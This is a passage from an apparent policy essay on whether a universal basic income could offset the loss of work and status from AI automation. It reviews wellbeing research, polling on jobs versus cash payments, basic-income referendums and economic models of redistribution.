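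An experiment can separate the effects of money and work more clearly. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees have no legal right to work, and randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks. The employment group was paid to walk around their part of the camp four times a day and record on picture sheets what their neighbours were doing. The cash group received the same amount for answering a five-minute survey each week, and the comparison group received a small fee for the same survey.

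| Group | Pay per week | Work | Change in wellbeing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50 taka ($0.60) | None | – |
| Cash | 450 taka ($5.30) | None | +0.06 |
| Employment | 450 taka ($5.30) | About 3 days a week, 2.5 hours a day | +0.21 |

The last column shows the difference from the comparison group on an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction. The gain from cash was small enough to be due to chance. The job reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar began the study 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not. Those given the job also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, although the job required neither skill. After the eight weeks, 66 percent of them were willing to give up a cash payment to work another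 week without pay.

Hussam and colleagues tried to find out which part of the job helped. Some workers received a calendar of their working days in advance, but the added structure made no difference. Social contact explained little either, as most refugees already spent hours a day with other people. The clearest difference was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men rated themselves higher with the job and lower with only the cash, although they brought home the same amount. Women rated themselves higher in both cases.

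This result complicates the case for universal payments. If every adult receives the same sum, a husband who used to support his family contributes no more than his wife does. The independence this gives her is one of the best arguments for paying individuals rather than households, but her husband loses the role that seems to have mattered most to the men in the camp.

The job was light and part-time, and the employer was kind, so the experiment does not show that any work is better than none. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other settings, and eight weeks of cash cannot show what a secure lifelong income would do. In the longer cash trials, the gains in wellbeing faded in the United States but mostly lasted in Germany. Even in the camp, cash alone significantly raised life satisfaction, one part of the index.

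### Does unemployment hurt less when it is common?

If unemployment hurts partly because people are failing to do what others expect, it should hurt less where many people are out of work. Clark (2003) tested this in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, using seven rounds of a British household survey. Unemployed people felt better when unemployment in their region was higher, or when a partner or someone else in their household was also out of work. The effect was far stronger for men.

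A German study gives an idea of how quickly the harm might shrink. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Unemployment as a social norm in Germany*, compared the life satisfaction of employed and unemployed people, on a scale from 0 to 10, across federal states and periods. For men, the gap between the two groups, G, was roughly

G = 1.92 − 0.03u

where u is the unemployment rate in percent. At 4 percent unemployment the gap is 1.8 points, and at 20 percent it is 1.32. If the line continued, the gap would disappear at 64 percent. That is far outside the range of the data, which ends below 25 percent, so it shows only how gradual the effect is. The gap also narrows for an unwelcome reason, because employed men become less satisfied as unemployment rises around them. Among women, the gap did not shrink at all.

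Even this modest effect is disputed. In *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?*, Oesch and Lipps (2013) used the same German survey with four more years of data, and a Swiss survey. They found that losing a job hurts as much in regions with high unemployment as in regions with low unemployment, and that people do not get used to being unemployed. Two teams reached opposite conclusions from largely the same data, so the effect of local unemployment is probably small, at least at the rates Germany has experienced.

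### What changes at retirement

Retirement is a better test of social expectations, because someone who retires after years of unemployment has as much free time as before and about the same income, but nobody expects them to work anymore. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) followed 696 long-term unemployed Germans into retirement, along with about 2,100 people who retired from a job.

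The average life satisfaction of unemployed people rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when they retired, while the average for people who retired from a job stayed at 7.2. VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, by the same researchers, puts the gain for a typical man living with a partner at about 0.3 points after adjusting for health, income and other differences. By comparison, marriage raises life satisfaction by about 0.2 points. Women who had not been unemployed earlier in their lives hardly gained from retiring.

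Hetschko and colleagues explain the gain with a theory of identity, in which people judge themselves by the standards of their group. An unemployed man of 59 fails the standard for people of working age, but at 61 he meets the standard for pensioners. Consistent with this, VoxEU also describes a finding that the long-term unemployed feel about as good over the course of a day as people with jobs, but rate their lives as a whole lower.

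Some of the gain may simply be relief at no longer having to send applications and receive rejections. Men who had been looking for work before they retired gained nearly 0.7 points. A basic income would bring the same relief at any age.

The gap in satisfaction between the two groups shrank by only a third at retirement, from about 1.05 points to 0.7. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects the lower incomes and poorer health of people who had been unemployed, because Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for such differences and found no lasting harm from having ended a career out of work.

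A 35-year-old on a universal payment would not automatically have a pensioner's status. Most German pensioners had paid into the system for many years, and the study included only people who did not intend to work again. The engineer might keep hoping for a job for a decade, and nobody could tell her when to stop.

### What lottery winners gain

Lottery prizes help separate the effect of money from the effect of losing a job. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) reports a survey of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, mainly because they were more satisfied with their finances, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

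The same pattern appeared among the refugees who received only cash. Their life satisfaction rose, but their depression and stress did not clearly improve. Money therefore seems to have a lasting effect on how people judge their lives. The German unemployed suffered most in this same respect, so a generous payment could make up for some of their loss.

But lottery winners become richer than their neighbours, whereas a universal payment raises everyone's income together. Winners can also keep their jobs if they enjoy them. The Swedish results are good evidence that financial security remains worth having for decades, but much weaker evidence that it would satisfy someone who had lost a profession.

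### Positional goods

A positional good is something whose value depends on having more of it than others, such as a home in the most desired street. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* quotes the original definition, which covers things that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and things that crowding spoils. A quiet beach is in the second group because it stops being quiet once everyone can afford to go there.

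Status and senior jobs are positional too. However rich a country becomes, half of its people will be below the middle of any ranking, and a company will have only a few people at the top. Fred Hirsch argues in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that growth therefore satisfies people less and less as they come to care more about such goods. *Progress on Tiptoe*, The Harvard Crimson's 1977 review of the book, compares the problem to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe for a better view and soon everyone else does too.

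Suppose four households want the two homes for rent on a town's most desired street. Each will spend up to 30 percent of its income to live there, and the landlord accepts the two highest offers. The last column assumes that the three workers lose their jobs and everyone, including the investor, receives the $60,000 high income.

| Household and income today | Highest offer today | If all incomes double | With the high income and no wages |
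|---|---|---|---|
| Investor, $200,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $78,000 |
| Engineer, $180,000 | $54,000 | $108,000 | $18,000 |
| Bookkeeper, $68,000 | $20,400 | $40,800 | $18,000 |
| Shop worker, $35,000 | $10,500 | $21,000 | $18,000 |

If all incomes double, the investor and the engineer still live on the street. To outbid the bookkeeper, they now have to pay a little over $40,800 instead of a little over $20,400, so the landlord gains, but nobody else moves in.

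With the high income, the investor keeps one home and the other three households make equal offers for the second. If the landlord draws lots, the engineer's chance of living there falls from certainty to one in three. She used to earn more than five times as much as the shop worker, and now they have the same income. She can still afford a good home somewhere else, but no flat payment would restore her old advantage, because the others would receive it too.

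The other workers gain what she loses. The bookkeeper and the shop worker had no chance of a place on the street before, and now each has a one-in-three chance. Flat payments cannot increase the total amount of rank, but they can spread it more evenly among people who used to live by wages. The investor would still be ahead of all three.

Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are limited in this way but finds Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy. One reason to be more hopeful is that people do not all compete in a single ranking. Someone with an average income can be the best singer in a choir or the most trusted coach at a football club, and people with more free time could start more choirs and clubs. That would not create a third home on the street, but people might care less about living there.

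### Will the loss of status last?

One could predict from this evidence that people who lose their jobs will feel the loss of status no matter how much the government pays them. But one could also predict that the feeling will fade once few people work, because nobody will expect anyone to have a job.

The retirement study is the strongest evidence that the harm of being without a job could fade. Clark's British results and the widow in Marienthal also support this. Winkelmann and Winkelmann found no comparable fall in life satisfaction among people outside the labour force, such as students and homemakers. Being without a job seems to hurt much less when a person has an accepted reason for it.

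However, unemployment was already normal in both Marienthal and the Rohingya camps. Only about one refugee in nine had worked in the month before the experiment, yet many were depressed, and a part-time job helped them. These cases don't show that people can never adapt, because residents of both places were poor, most wanted work, and both communities still regarded a job as the proper way to live.

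Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a survey in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 people to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Fewer than 30 percent, even among young people and non-voters, saw the freedom to follow their interests as a good thing. Most agreed that jobs give people dignity and purpose. The respondents grew up expecting to work and were imagining this future, so their answers are better evidence of how people might feel at the start of such a change than at its end.

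Some parts of the loss would probably last longer than others. Shame about not working depends on what other people expect, so it should weaken as joblessness spreads, though slowly. The engineer would feel her fall in rank for as long as she compared herself with her former position, but her daughter, who never held that position, would not feel the same fall. The need to be useful to someone seems likely to last longer, since the refugees felt it where almost nobody had a job.

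The worst period may therefore be the transition, when many people have lost their jobs but most of their neighbours have not. At 15 percent unemployment, the German line still puts the gap for men at 1.47 points, about four fifths of the gap at 4 percent. Clark found that people whose wellbeing fell most when they lost their jobs were less likely to stay unemployed, so easing the shame of unemployment while employers still need staff might lead more people to stop looking for work.

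Jobs could also become a positional good if they were scarce. If nine in ten adults lived on the same payment, those who still had jobs would have a higher income and proof that somebody needed them. People might then admire workers more than they do now, even if nobody blamed the rest for not working.

### What policy can do about purpose

Amodei considers purpose more important than income, but thinks policy cannot supply it directly and can only give people time to find it. He is optimistic that they will. Machines can already do better at chess, Go and mountain climbing, yet people still devote their lives to these activities and others still revere them for it.

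People still play chess although computers play it better, which is good evidence that people don't give up every activity in which machines surpass them. The example is less reassuring about losing a job. A local club offers company, regular meetings and something to improve at, and a flat payment would give its members more time to play. But only a few players become famous, and an amateur's family does not depend on the result of a match. A clerk or nurse replaced by a machine loses the knowledge that other people need their work.

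Governments can do more about this than Amodei suggests. The job in the Rohingya camps was a deliberate intervention, and it improved people's mental health within eight weeks. Jahoda reached a similar view when she returned to Marienthal in late 1933. According to Christian Fleck's introduction to *Marienthal*, she argued for a public work scheme because she thought only work could overcome the villagers' resignation, even though she strongly opposed the authoritarian government that ran it.

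A job guarantee might therefore help displaced workers in ways that a larger cheque would not. It would work best while useful tasks remained for people to do. The refugees believed they were collecting information that aid organisations needed. Workers who knew that a machine could do their task better might still enjoy the routine and the company, but they would find it harder to believe that anyone needed them.

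## What voters say, and how they have voted so far

When pollsters make Americans choose between jobs and cheques, most choose jobs. In March 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people what the government should prioritise to protect Americans from job losses caused by AI. The firm's report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, shows that 54 percent chose creating good-paying jobs and 17 percent chose direct income support. Another 15 percent wanted the government to stay out of it, and the rest were not sure. Even people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 preferred jobs, by 57 percent to 21.

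The wording favored jobs because people had to compare "good-paying jobs" with money for "basic needs", which is roughly the choice between a decent wage and a basic income. The result might have been closer if both options had offered the same income.

### Is the preference for jobs real?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, dismisses the whole report as a Democratic messaging document. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* focuses on another question from the March survey. That question asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or encourage companies to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. Respondents favoured helping workers by 58 percent to 20. ITIF objects that the question assumes workers and companies cannot both gain.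 It also points to a sample political advertisement on the report's last page, which claims that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years.

ITIF is right about both. The advertisement's figure is far above any serious forecast, including Goldman's 9 percent over ten years. ITIF is less convincing when it argues that Blue Rose primed respondents to give the answers it wanted by asking whether the economy is "rigged for the elite", because the figures for that question come from a separate survey three months earlier.

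Other pollsters who worded the choice differently also found that people prefer jobs. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about guaranteed jobs and a guaranteed income. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that 52 percent worldwide preferred jobs and 39 percent preferred income. The gap was smaller in North America, at 47.2 to 40.8 percent, according to the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, though probably few participants lived there. Only 26.6 percent of participants said their current job met their own standard for a good job, so many people seem to want guaranteed jobs that are better than the ones they have.

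Even in the survey Ramamurti reports, which asked about a world with almost no paid work, more people preferred a job guarantee to a basic income. Consistent Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income, middle-aged people were more evenly split, and Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters preferred guaranteed jobs. The answers are a little odd, because a government would struggle to find useful jobs for everyone in an economy that hardly needs human work. People may have been expressing how much they value work rather than judging whether a job guarantee would succeed.

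Voters can support both job programmes and cash payments. In 2026 the left-wing polling group Data for Progress asked voters about several uses for a tax on AI companies and let them support more than one. Job training for displaced workers and a job creation programme each had 74 percent support, expanded unemployment insurance had 70 percent, and UBI came last with 59 percent. In reply, Santens made the fair point that UBI was the only policy on the list that would also help people who keep their jobs but earn less.

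### The test of 79 policies

The largest test of these ideas comes from the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), whose founders include the pollster David Shor and Stef Feldman, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. According to *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*, they want policymakers in Washington, particularly liberals, to take the economic effects of AI more seriously. Blue Rose, which works with CSAIP, tested 79 policies for CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). People read very short arguments for and against a policy, then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option.

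Sixty-one of the policies had more supporters than opponents after people read arguments on both sides. The dozen most popular led by about 40 points, or roughly 70 percent to 30. CSAIP found strong support for retraining, compensating workers whose jobs AI automates, and strengthening the existing safety net.

A basic income belongs to one of the less popular groups of policies. CSAIP sorted its ideas into taxation, income support, work and training, and ownership. Work and training policies had significantly more support than the other three groups. CSAIP also warns that some policies large enough to address the problem "face an uphill battle" with the public.

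Mentioning AI does not seem to make a policy more popular. Of the 48 policies that mentioned it, 31 had majority support, compared with 30 of the 31 that did not (calculated by subtraction). CSAIP included ordinary economic proposals as a baseline, and people may trust those more because they are familiar. The comparison would be more informative if the same policy had appeared with and without a reference to AI.

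### Why support for a basic income ranges from 26 to 62 percent

Polls that ask about a basic income on its own give very different results. An NPR and Marist poll, prompted by Andrew Yang's presidential campaign, found some of the lowest support, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Just 26% of American voters support a universal basic income*. Pew Research Center (2020) asked about nearly the same payment a year or so later. The Nation's *Could a Universal Basic Income Become a Political Reality?* and Basic Income Earth Network (2018) both cover an earlier Data for Progress poll of more than 1,500 people. Support was much higher in Verasight's *More Americans support Universal Basic Income than oppose it* (2023) and in a poll by Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, reported in The Western Journal.

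| Poll | Payment | Who would pay | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR/Marist, in Washington Examiner | $1,000 a month | Not stated | 26% |
| Data for Progress, in The Nation | $1,000 a month | People earning over $150,000 | 38% |
| Pew Research Center | About $1,000 a month | Not stated | 45% |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | Not stated | AI companies | 59% |
| Verasight, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | 60% |
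| Heartland/Rasmussen, in The Western Journal | Not stated | Technology companies | 62% |

Some of the variation in support comes from the answer options each poll offered. In the older Data for Progress poll, 38 percent supported the payment, 40 percent opposed it and 22 percent took neither side. Among those who took a side, support was 38 out of 78, or 49 percent, which is close to Pew's figure. Verasight's respondents had to agree or disagree, so everyone who leaned slightly in favour counted as a supporter.

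The three polls with a stated payment found less support than the three without one. People who hear only "universal basic income" can imagine whatever sum they like, while $1,000 a month for every adult may sound expensive or like too little to live on. The polls were also taken in different years, so the amount may not explain the whole difference. When Pew ran its survey in August 2020, for example, millions of households had just received pandemic relief cheques.

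Whether naming a tax reduces support depends on who would pay it. A tax on technology companies has no obvious cost to most respondents. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 49 percent of respondents preferred to pay for protecting workers from AI with a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, while 27 percent chose a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Both Harris voters (47 percent) and Trump voters (50 percent) preferred the AI tax.

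The Heartland result is persuasive because the sponsor would presumably have preferred a different answer. The article in The Western Journal calls some of the proposed responses to AI "far more troubling" than public anxiety about it, yet 60 percent of conservatives in the poll supported the payment. But these questions describe a payment that the proposed tax may not be able to fund. A tax on AI companies alone could not raise nearly enough today to pay every adult $1,000 a month, which would take most of the profits of all American companies. The 59 or 62 percent of voters who support the idea have not said whether they would support a payment of $50 a month, or a tax on their own shopping to make up the difference.

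Opposing arguments can reduce support quickly. The same NPR/Marist poll found that 70 percent favoured letting people choose Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, but only 41 percent favoured a version that would replace private insurance. CSAIP's method partly guards against this, but the one sentence of opposition it includes is much weaker than months of advertising. CSAIP treats the results as a first reading rather than a forecast.

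Freeland, of Princeton University's Survey Research Center, found that roughly as many people supported a basic income as opposed it, but could shift the answers in either direction by changing which questions came first.

Polls that make people choose between two policies also give different results from polls that let them pick several. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,000 adults could choose any of seven ideas. The most popular, at 39.9 percent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres that would fund a dividend for all Americans. Retraining came next at 37.3 percent, a difference well within the margin of error, so a universal payment did about as well as retraining when people could choose both. The word "dividend" may have helped, since it suggests a return on something the public owns rather than a government benefit.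 Only 8.7 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing.

Pollsters also get different answers when they ask people to assume that AI has already destroyed many jobs. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Voters said they would support far-reaching measures, such as a job guarantee or a basic income, if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. Yet only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. What voters expect to want in a crisis is weak evidence that they would vote for a basic income now.

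In 2019, Gallup asked about a basic income as support for workers displaced by AI. A slight majority of Americans still opposed it, while about three quarters of people in Britain and Canada were in favour, according to Hot Air's *Universal Basic Income has majority support in the UK and Canada* (2019). The American opposition was largely partisan. In Pew's survey the following year, 78 percent of Republicans and people who leaned Republican opposed $1,000 a month, including 62 percent who opposed it strongly. Opinion also varied by age, with young people in favour by about two to one and 72 percent of people aged 65 and over against, according to the World Economic Forum's *The majority of Americans are against a universal basic income* (2020).

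### Public ownership of AI companies

The boldest ownership proposal polls better than most versions of a basic income. In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund, as Senator Sanders proposes. Diamant (2026) reports in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* that 69 percent said yes, and 64 percent did when the question named Sanders as a supporter. Verasight found that 48 percent of Republicans supported the transfer even when the question named him. Support was similar at all levels of income and education, and reached 81 percent among people under 30.

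Ramamurti reports similar answers to a question about who should own the robots and AI systems in a world almost without paid work. More people chose an equal share for every citizen than any other option. Trump voters were somewhat more likely than Democrats to favour private ownership, but more of them favoured sharing than private ownership.

It is hard to know how firm this support is. In the wording Schena (2026) gives, the question mentioned the transfer of stock but left out its effect on people's pension funds, which own shares in many of the same companies. It also left out that the fund might pay about $85 a month per person. CSAIP considers ownership and taxation the least familiar ways of dealing with AI's effects on the economy, so opponents would have many arguments that voters have not heard yet. Support fell only five points when the question named a senator whom many Republicans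 dislike, which is a good sign for the proposal, but a campaign funded by the companies would be a much harder test.

### A high income against a basic one

No published poll seems to have asked Americans to compare a basic payment with a high one. Jerusalem Demsas, editor of The Argument, pointed out when discussing her magazine's survey that a voter who supports "UBI" might mean $15,000 a year or $50,000.

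A larger payment could be more popular because most voters would gain more from it, or less popular because they would think it unaffordable and worry that people would stop working. No poll has compared the two sizes of payment, but one would be easy to run. A pollster could divide a large sample at random, ask half about a payment of $1,000 a month and the other half about $5,000, and name the same kind of tax for both, at the rate each payment requires.

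The closest evidence is about work rather than money, and it suggests that Musk's version of the future would be unpopular. In a recent Blue Rose survey of just over 2,000 Americans about the outcomes that AI companies describe as success, 65 percent rejected a world without work, 20 percent welcomed it and 15 percent were unsure (Teslo 2026, *Building an unpopular world*). People who dislike that world might still want $5,000 a month if it arrives, but a politician who presented a universal high income as the reward for giving up work would be promising a future that only 20 percent of respondents welcomed.

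Voters may respond better to a promise to protect their old standard of living. The advertisement that ITIF criticised guarantees a new job to anyone replaced by AI, with their income protected up to $250,000 and their home safe as long as they are willing to work. Under that promise, the software engineer on $180,000 would keep her whole salary. Blue Rose Research presents the script as an example of the messages that most increase support for Democrats. Its tests measured how videos changed voting intentions, not whether people thought the policies would work. The script also tells viewers that anyone who doubts the cost is lying.

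In April 2026, Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* asked registered voters how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI keeps taking over more work. Most of the nearly 1,000 replies fell into a few groups. Many named care and human connection as work that machines could not replace, others recommended skilled trades, and some questioned whether earned income should remain the basis of people's lives.

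### Votes in Switzerland, Oregon and Hamburg

Voters have been more cautious in elections than in polls. On 5 June 2016, the Swiss rejected a national basic income by 76.9 percent to 23.1, with a majority against it in every canton. The proposed constitutional article required an income that would let everyone live in dignity and take part in public life, but left the amount and the funding to later laws. Campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month, but voters did not know whether parliament would adopt that amount.

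Opponents objected mainly to the plan's cost and its effect on work. The government warned that it would need new taxes or spending cuts to cover a shortfall of 25 billion francs a year. It also expected many low-paid workers to quit. Under the campaigners' plan, someone earning 2,000 francs a month would have handed over the whole wage and received 2,500 francs, the same amount they would have had without working. Some opponents also argued that the payment would attract migrants from poorer countries.

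Supporters warned about automation, but Swiss unemployment was only a little above 3 percent at the time. The result shows that a large majority did not want a basic income while the country was prosperous and had plenty of jobs. It is much weaker evidence of how the same people would vote if those jobs had gone.

Oregon's vote in November 2024 is a better test of the American polls, because companies would have funded the payments. Measure 118 would have raised the minimum tax on large companies' sales in the state and divided the money among all residents, an estimated $1,600 each per year. More than three quarters of voters rejected it. Opponents, who included leading politicians from both parties, said companies would pass the tax on through higher prices and the measure would leave less money for public services.

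The Oregon tax applied to sales of ordinary goods such as groceries, so customers could easily imagine paying it. A tax on AI companies might be harder to defeat, but the size of the Oregon loss is a reason to doubt that 59 or 62 percent support would last through a campaign.

In October 2025, Hamburg voted on a much smaller proposal, a three-year trial of a basic income for 2,000 residents, and about 63 percent voted against it. The trial would have cost the city up to €50 million, or roughly €26 per resident. Opponents said that the city had better uses for the money and that earlier trials, including the Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, had already answered most of the questions. Hamburg's voters approved a stricter climate target the same day, so they were not just rejecting everything on the ballot.

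The Hamburg result is discouraging for advocates who hope that trials will gradually win people over. Germany had just finished its best-known trial, with encouraging results, but most voters in one of its richest cities did not want to pay for another.

### What governments have said

No government of a large country has adopted a universal basic income in response to AI. Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, came closest to suggesting one in January 2026, when he told the *Financial Times* that the country would have to consider some form of basic income, together with lifelong retraining, for workers in industries that disappear. He said people in government were discussing the idea, but it was not government policy.

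In Germany, the 2025 agreement of Chancellor Friedrich Merz's coalition replaced the basic benefit for jobseekers with one that has stricter penalties for people who miss appointments or refuse work. Because the coalition wants more conditions on payments to the unemployed, it is unlikely to support unconditional payments to everyone.

President Trump would rather give the public shares in AI companies than cash, according to his vice president. Fortune (2026) explains that the arrangement was meant to need no public spending, which gives donated shares a political advantage over cheques.

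### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January 2027. They won partly by focusing on affordability and the economy, which registered voters ranked as their top issues in an AP-NORC survey just before the election. *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute commentary opposing a basic income, appeared two weeks later. The Democratic victory does not amount to a mandate for a basic income, because even among Harris voters, jobs were far more popular than cash.

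The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions. Progressive Democrats could join populist Republicans to limit the power of big technology companies and slow AI development, or moderates in both parties could work together to speed up adoption and keep the United States ahead. The centre, which is affiliated with ITIF, prefers the second. Neither coalition centres on a universal payment. The first might support taxes on AI companies or public ownership of their shares, while the second would be more likely to agree on training and help for displaced workers.

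Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A special budget procedure lets a simple majority pass many taxes and payments, but Trump could still veto the result, and the Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Until January 2029, a national basic income would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

Smaller measures have better prospects. Senator Wyden's bill to extend unemployment benefits, the Sanders bill and Representative Casar's token tax will all have to start again in the new Congress. But Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles taxes and unemployment insurance, so he is in line to lead it. In a Data for Progress poll, 70 percent of voters said they would support using an AI tax to expand unemployment insurance.

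Workers seem to prefer support through the transition, including wage insurance, to a cheque to sit it out. Fortune (2026) draws this conclusion from a poll by the Milken Institute and Harris. In the same poll, 68 percent of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with 27 percent of workers.

A public stake in AI companies is the only form of universal sharing that both Trump and Sanders have supported in some version. They disagree about how large the stake should be, whether companies should give the shares voluntarily, and whether the public should control the voting rights. A compromise near OpenAI's reported offer would be much easier to pass than the Sanders bill, but a 5 percent stake in that one company would pay each American only about $6 a year.

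## When voters would accept large redistribution

Neither proposal could pass in late 2026, when unemployment is low and few voters rank AI among their main concerns. Voters might become more willing to accept large redistribution if they expected to gain money from it, feared for their own jobs, thought the rich owed them something or faced an emergency. Some researchers worry that by then workers will have lost the power to insist on a payment.

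### Voting for more money

The standard theory of self-interest comes from Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). In their model, everyone pays the same percentage of their income in tax and the government divides the revenue equally, much like a basic income. People with lower incomes want a higher tax rate. No rate can win a majority without the voter with the middle income, so this median voter decides the rate.

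Suppose average income is $80,000 and the median voter earns $60,000. If taxes had no effect on how much people worked, a 10 percent tax would cost her $6,000 and pay her $8,000. A 100 percent tax would cost her $60,000 and pay her $80,000, so she would vote to make all incomes equal. Meltzer and Richard assume instead that people work less as the tax rises, and that she knows this. She raises the tax until

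A + t × dA/dt = M

Here A is average income, t is the tax rate and M is her own income. The left side is what a small tax increase would add to her payment, and the right side is what it would cost her.

Suppose a voter earns $60,000 whatever the tax rate, while every 10 percentage points of tax reduce average income by $5,000. A 20 percent tax lowers the average from $80,000 to $70,000, so she pays $12,000 and receives $14,000 as an equal share of the revenue, a gain of $2,000. At 10 or 30 percent she would gain only $1,500, and at 40 percent nothing.

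The next table shows what she would vote for if AI lowered her wage. In the last two rows, the economy has doubled, and the tax reduces average income by twice as many dollars.

| Average income before tax | Median voter's wage | Tax she prefers | Payment to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $60,000 | 20% | $14,000 |
| $80,000 | $40,000 | 40% | $24,000 |
| $80,000 | $0 | 80% | $32,000 |
| $160,000 | $60,000 | 50% | $55,000 |
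| $160,000 | $0 | 80% | $64,000 |

A voter who loses her whole wage chooses the tax that makes the payment as large as possible. Without economic growth, that payment is only $32,000, because a higher tax would shrink average income enough to lower the payment. These figures depend on how people are assumed to respond to taxes, but they suggest that self-interest could produce a basic income in an economy of the present size, while a high income of $60,000 would require an economy about twice as rich.

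### Why democracies redistribute less than this

In the first row, the theory already predicts $14,000 for everyone before AI has lowered any wages, and no democracy pays that. The comparison is not exact, because Meltzer and Richard count public services as well as cash. But the theory has also done badly in formal tests. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, looked for the predicted link between inequality and redistribution in American states from 1979 to 1991 and found little support for it.

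The model assumes that everyone's income comes from work. This is a major weakness when applying it to AI, which is likely to shift income to the owners of capital, who can often move it or hide it. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, argue that inequality in capital income leads to a smaller government when capital is hard to tax. Suppose $18,000 of the $80,000 average income comes from capital that the government cannot reach. The average taxable income is then $62,000, barely more than the median voter earns, so she would want a tax of only about 2 percent. She would still like a share of the capital income, but a higher tax on wages would not give her one.

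*Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution* (Moene and Wallerstein, 2001) reviews several other explanations, which concern what voters believe and who has influence. Rich people can spend more on lobbying as their share of income grows. Voters are more willing to help people like themselves, so a widening gap between the poor and the middle class can reduce support. Voters also care whether success comes from effort or luck. AI could weaken this last obstacle, since it is hard to blame an engineer's lack of effort when software has taken over work she did well.

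Politicians may also be less keen than voters. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected local officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). In the survey, 24 percent thought a basic income would be a beneficial response to AI and 58 percent disagreed. It was the only policy on the list that met strong opposition, while retraining had 76 percent support. These officials do not set national policy, but their answers suggest that a payment could be fairly popular with the public and still have few politicians willing to sponsor it.

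### Insurance against losing a good job

People may also support redistribution because they might need it themselves. Moene and Wallerstein showed that this motive can reverse the Meltzer-Richard result. Suppose a tax on wages pays benefits only to people without work, and the median voter's wage falls from $60,000 to $40,000 while the average wage and her risk of unemployment stay the same.

A 1 percent tax now costs her $400 instead of $600, but each dollar matters more to her. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of her income, each dollar matters 2.25 times as much as before, so the tax hurts her 1.5 times as much. The benefit she would receive if she lost her job has not changed, so she prefers to pay for less of it.

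A worker reacts differently to a benefit that also goes to people in work, because she collects it every year. Her support for it grows as her wage falls further behind the average. Data from 18 rich countries between 1980 and 1995 fit part of this pattern. According to a follow-up article, *Earnings Inequality and Welfare Spending*, more equal countries spent more on unemployment, sickness and disability benefits, while spending on pensions, health care and family benefits was barely related to inequality. If AI lowers ordinary wages without raising unemployment, the theory therefore predicts more support for a basic income, which workers also receive, than for more generous unemployment benefits.

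The prediction changes if AI makes job loss more likely for people who have felt safe. For simplicity, Moene and Wallerstein assume that high earners never lose their jobs. In his 2016 book *Risk Inequality and Welfare States*, the political scientist Philipp Rehm found that unemployment insurance has broader support where well-off people share more of the risk of unemployment, because more of them can imagine needing it.

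Suppose a country has equal numbers of office workers earning $120,000 and manual workers earning $40,000, and that unemployment insurance pays half of a lost wage for a year. Each year 8 percent of manual workers and 1 percent of office workers lose their jobs. A wage tax of about 1.4 percent covers the cost. Each office worker pays $1,650 and gets back $600 on average, so office workers have a financial reason to vote for cuts. If AI raises office workers' risk of job loss to 8 percent too, the tax rises to 4 percent. They each pay $4,800 and get back $4,800 on average, and they gain protection that private insurers would struggle to offer.

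A flat payment would suit threatened office workers much less than unemployment insurance. Giving everyone in this country $12,000 would require a 15 percent tax. An office worker with a job would pay $18,000 in tax and receive $12,000, while one without a job would receive $12,000 instead of $60,000 from unemployment insurance. These workers would therefore probably campaign first for benefits linked to their wages. They would have more reason to support a flat payment if they expected to be out of work for longer than the insurance lasts, or if their children could not find a first job.

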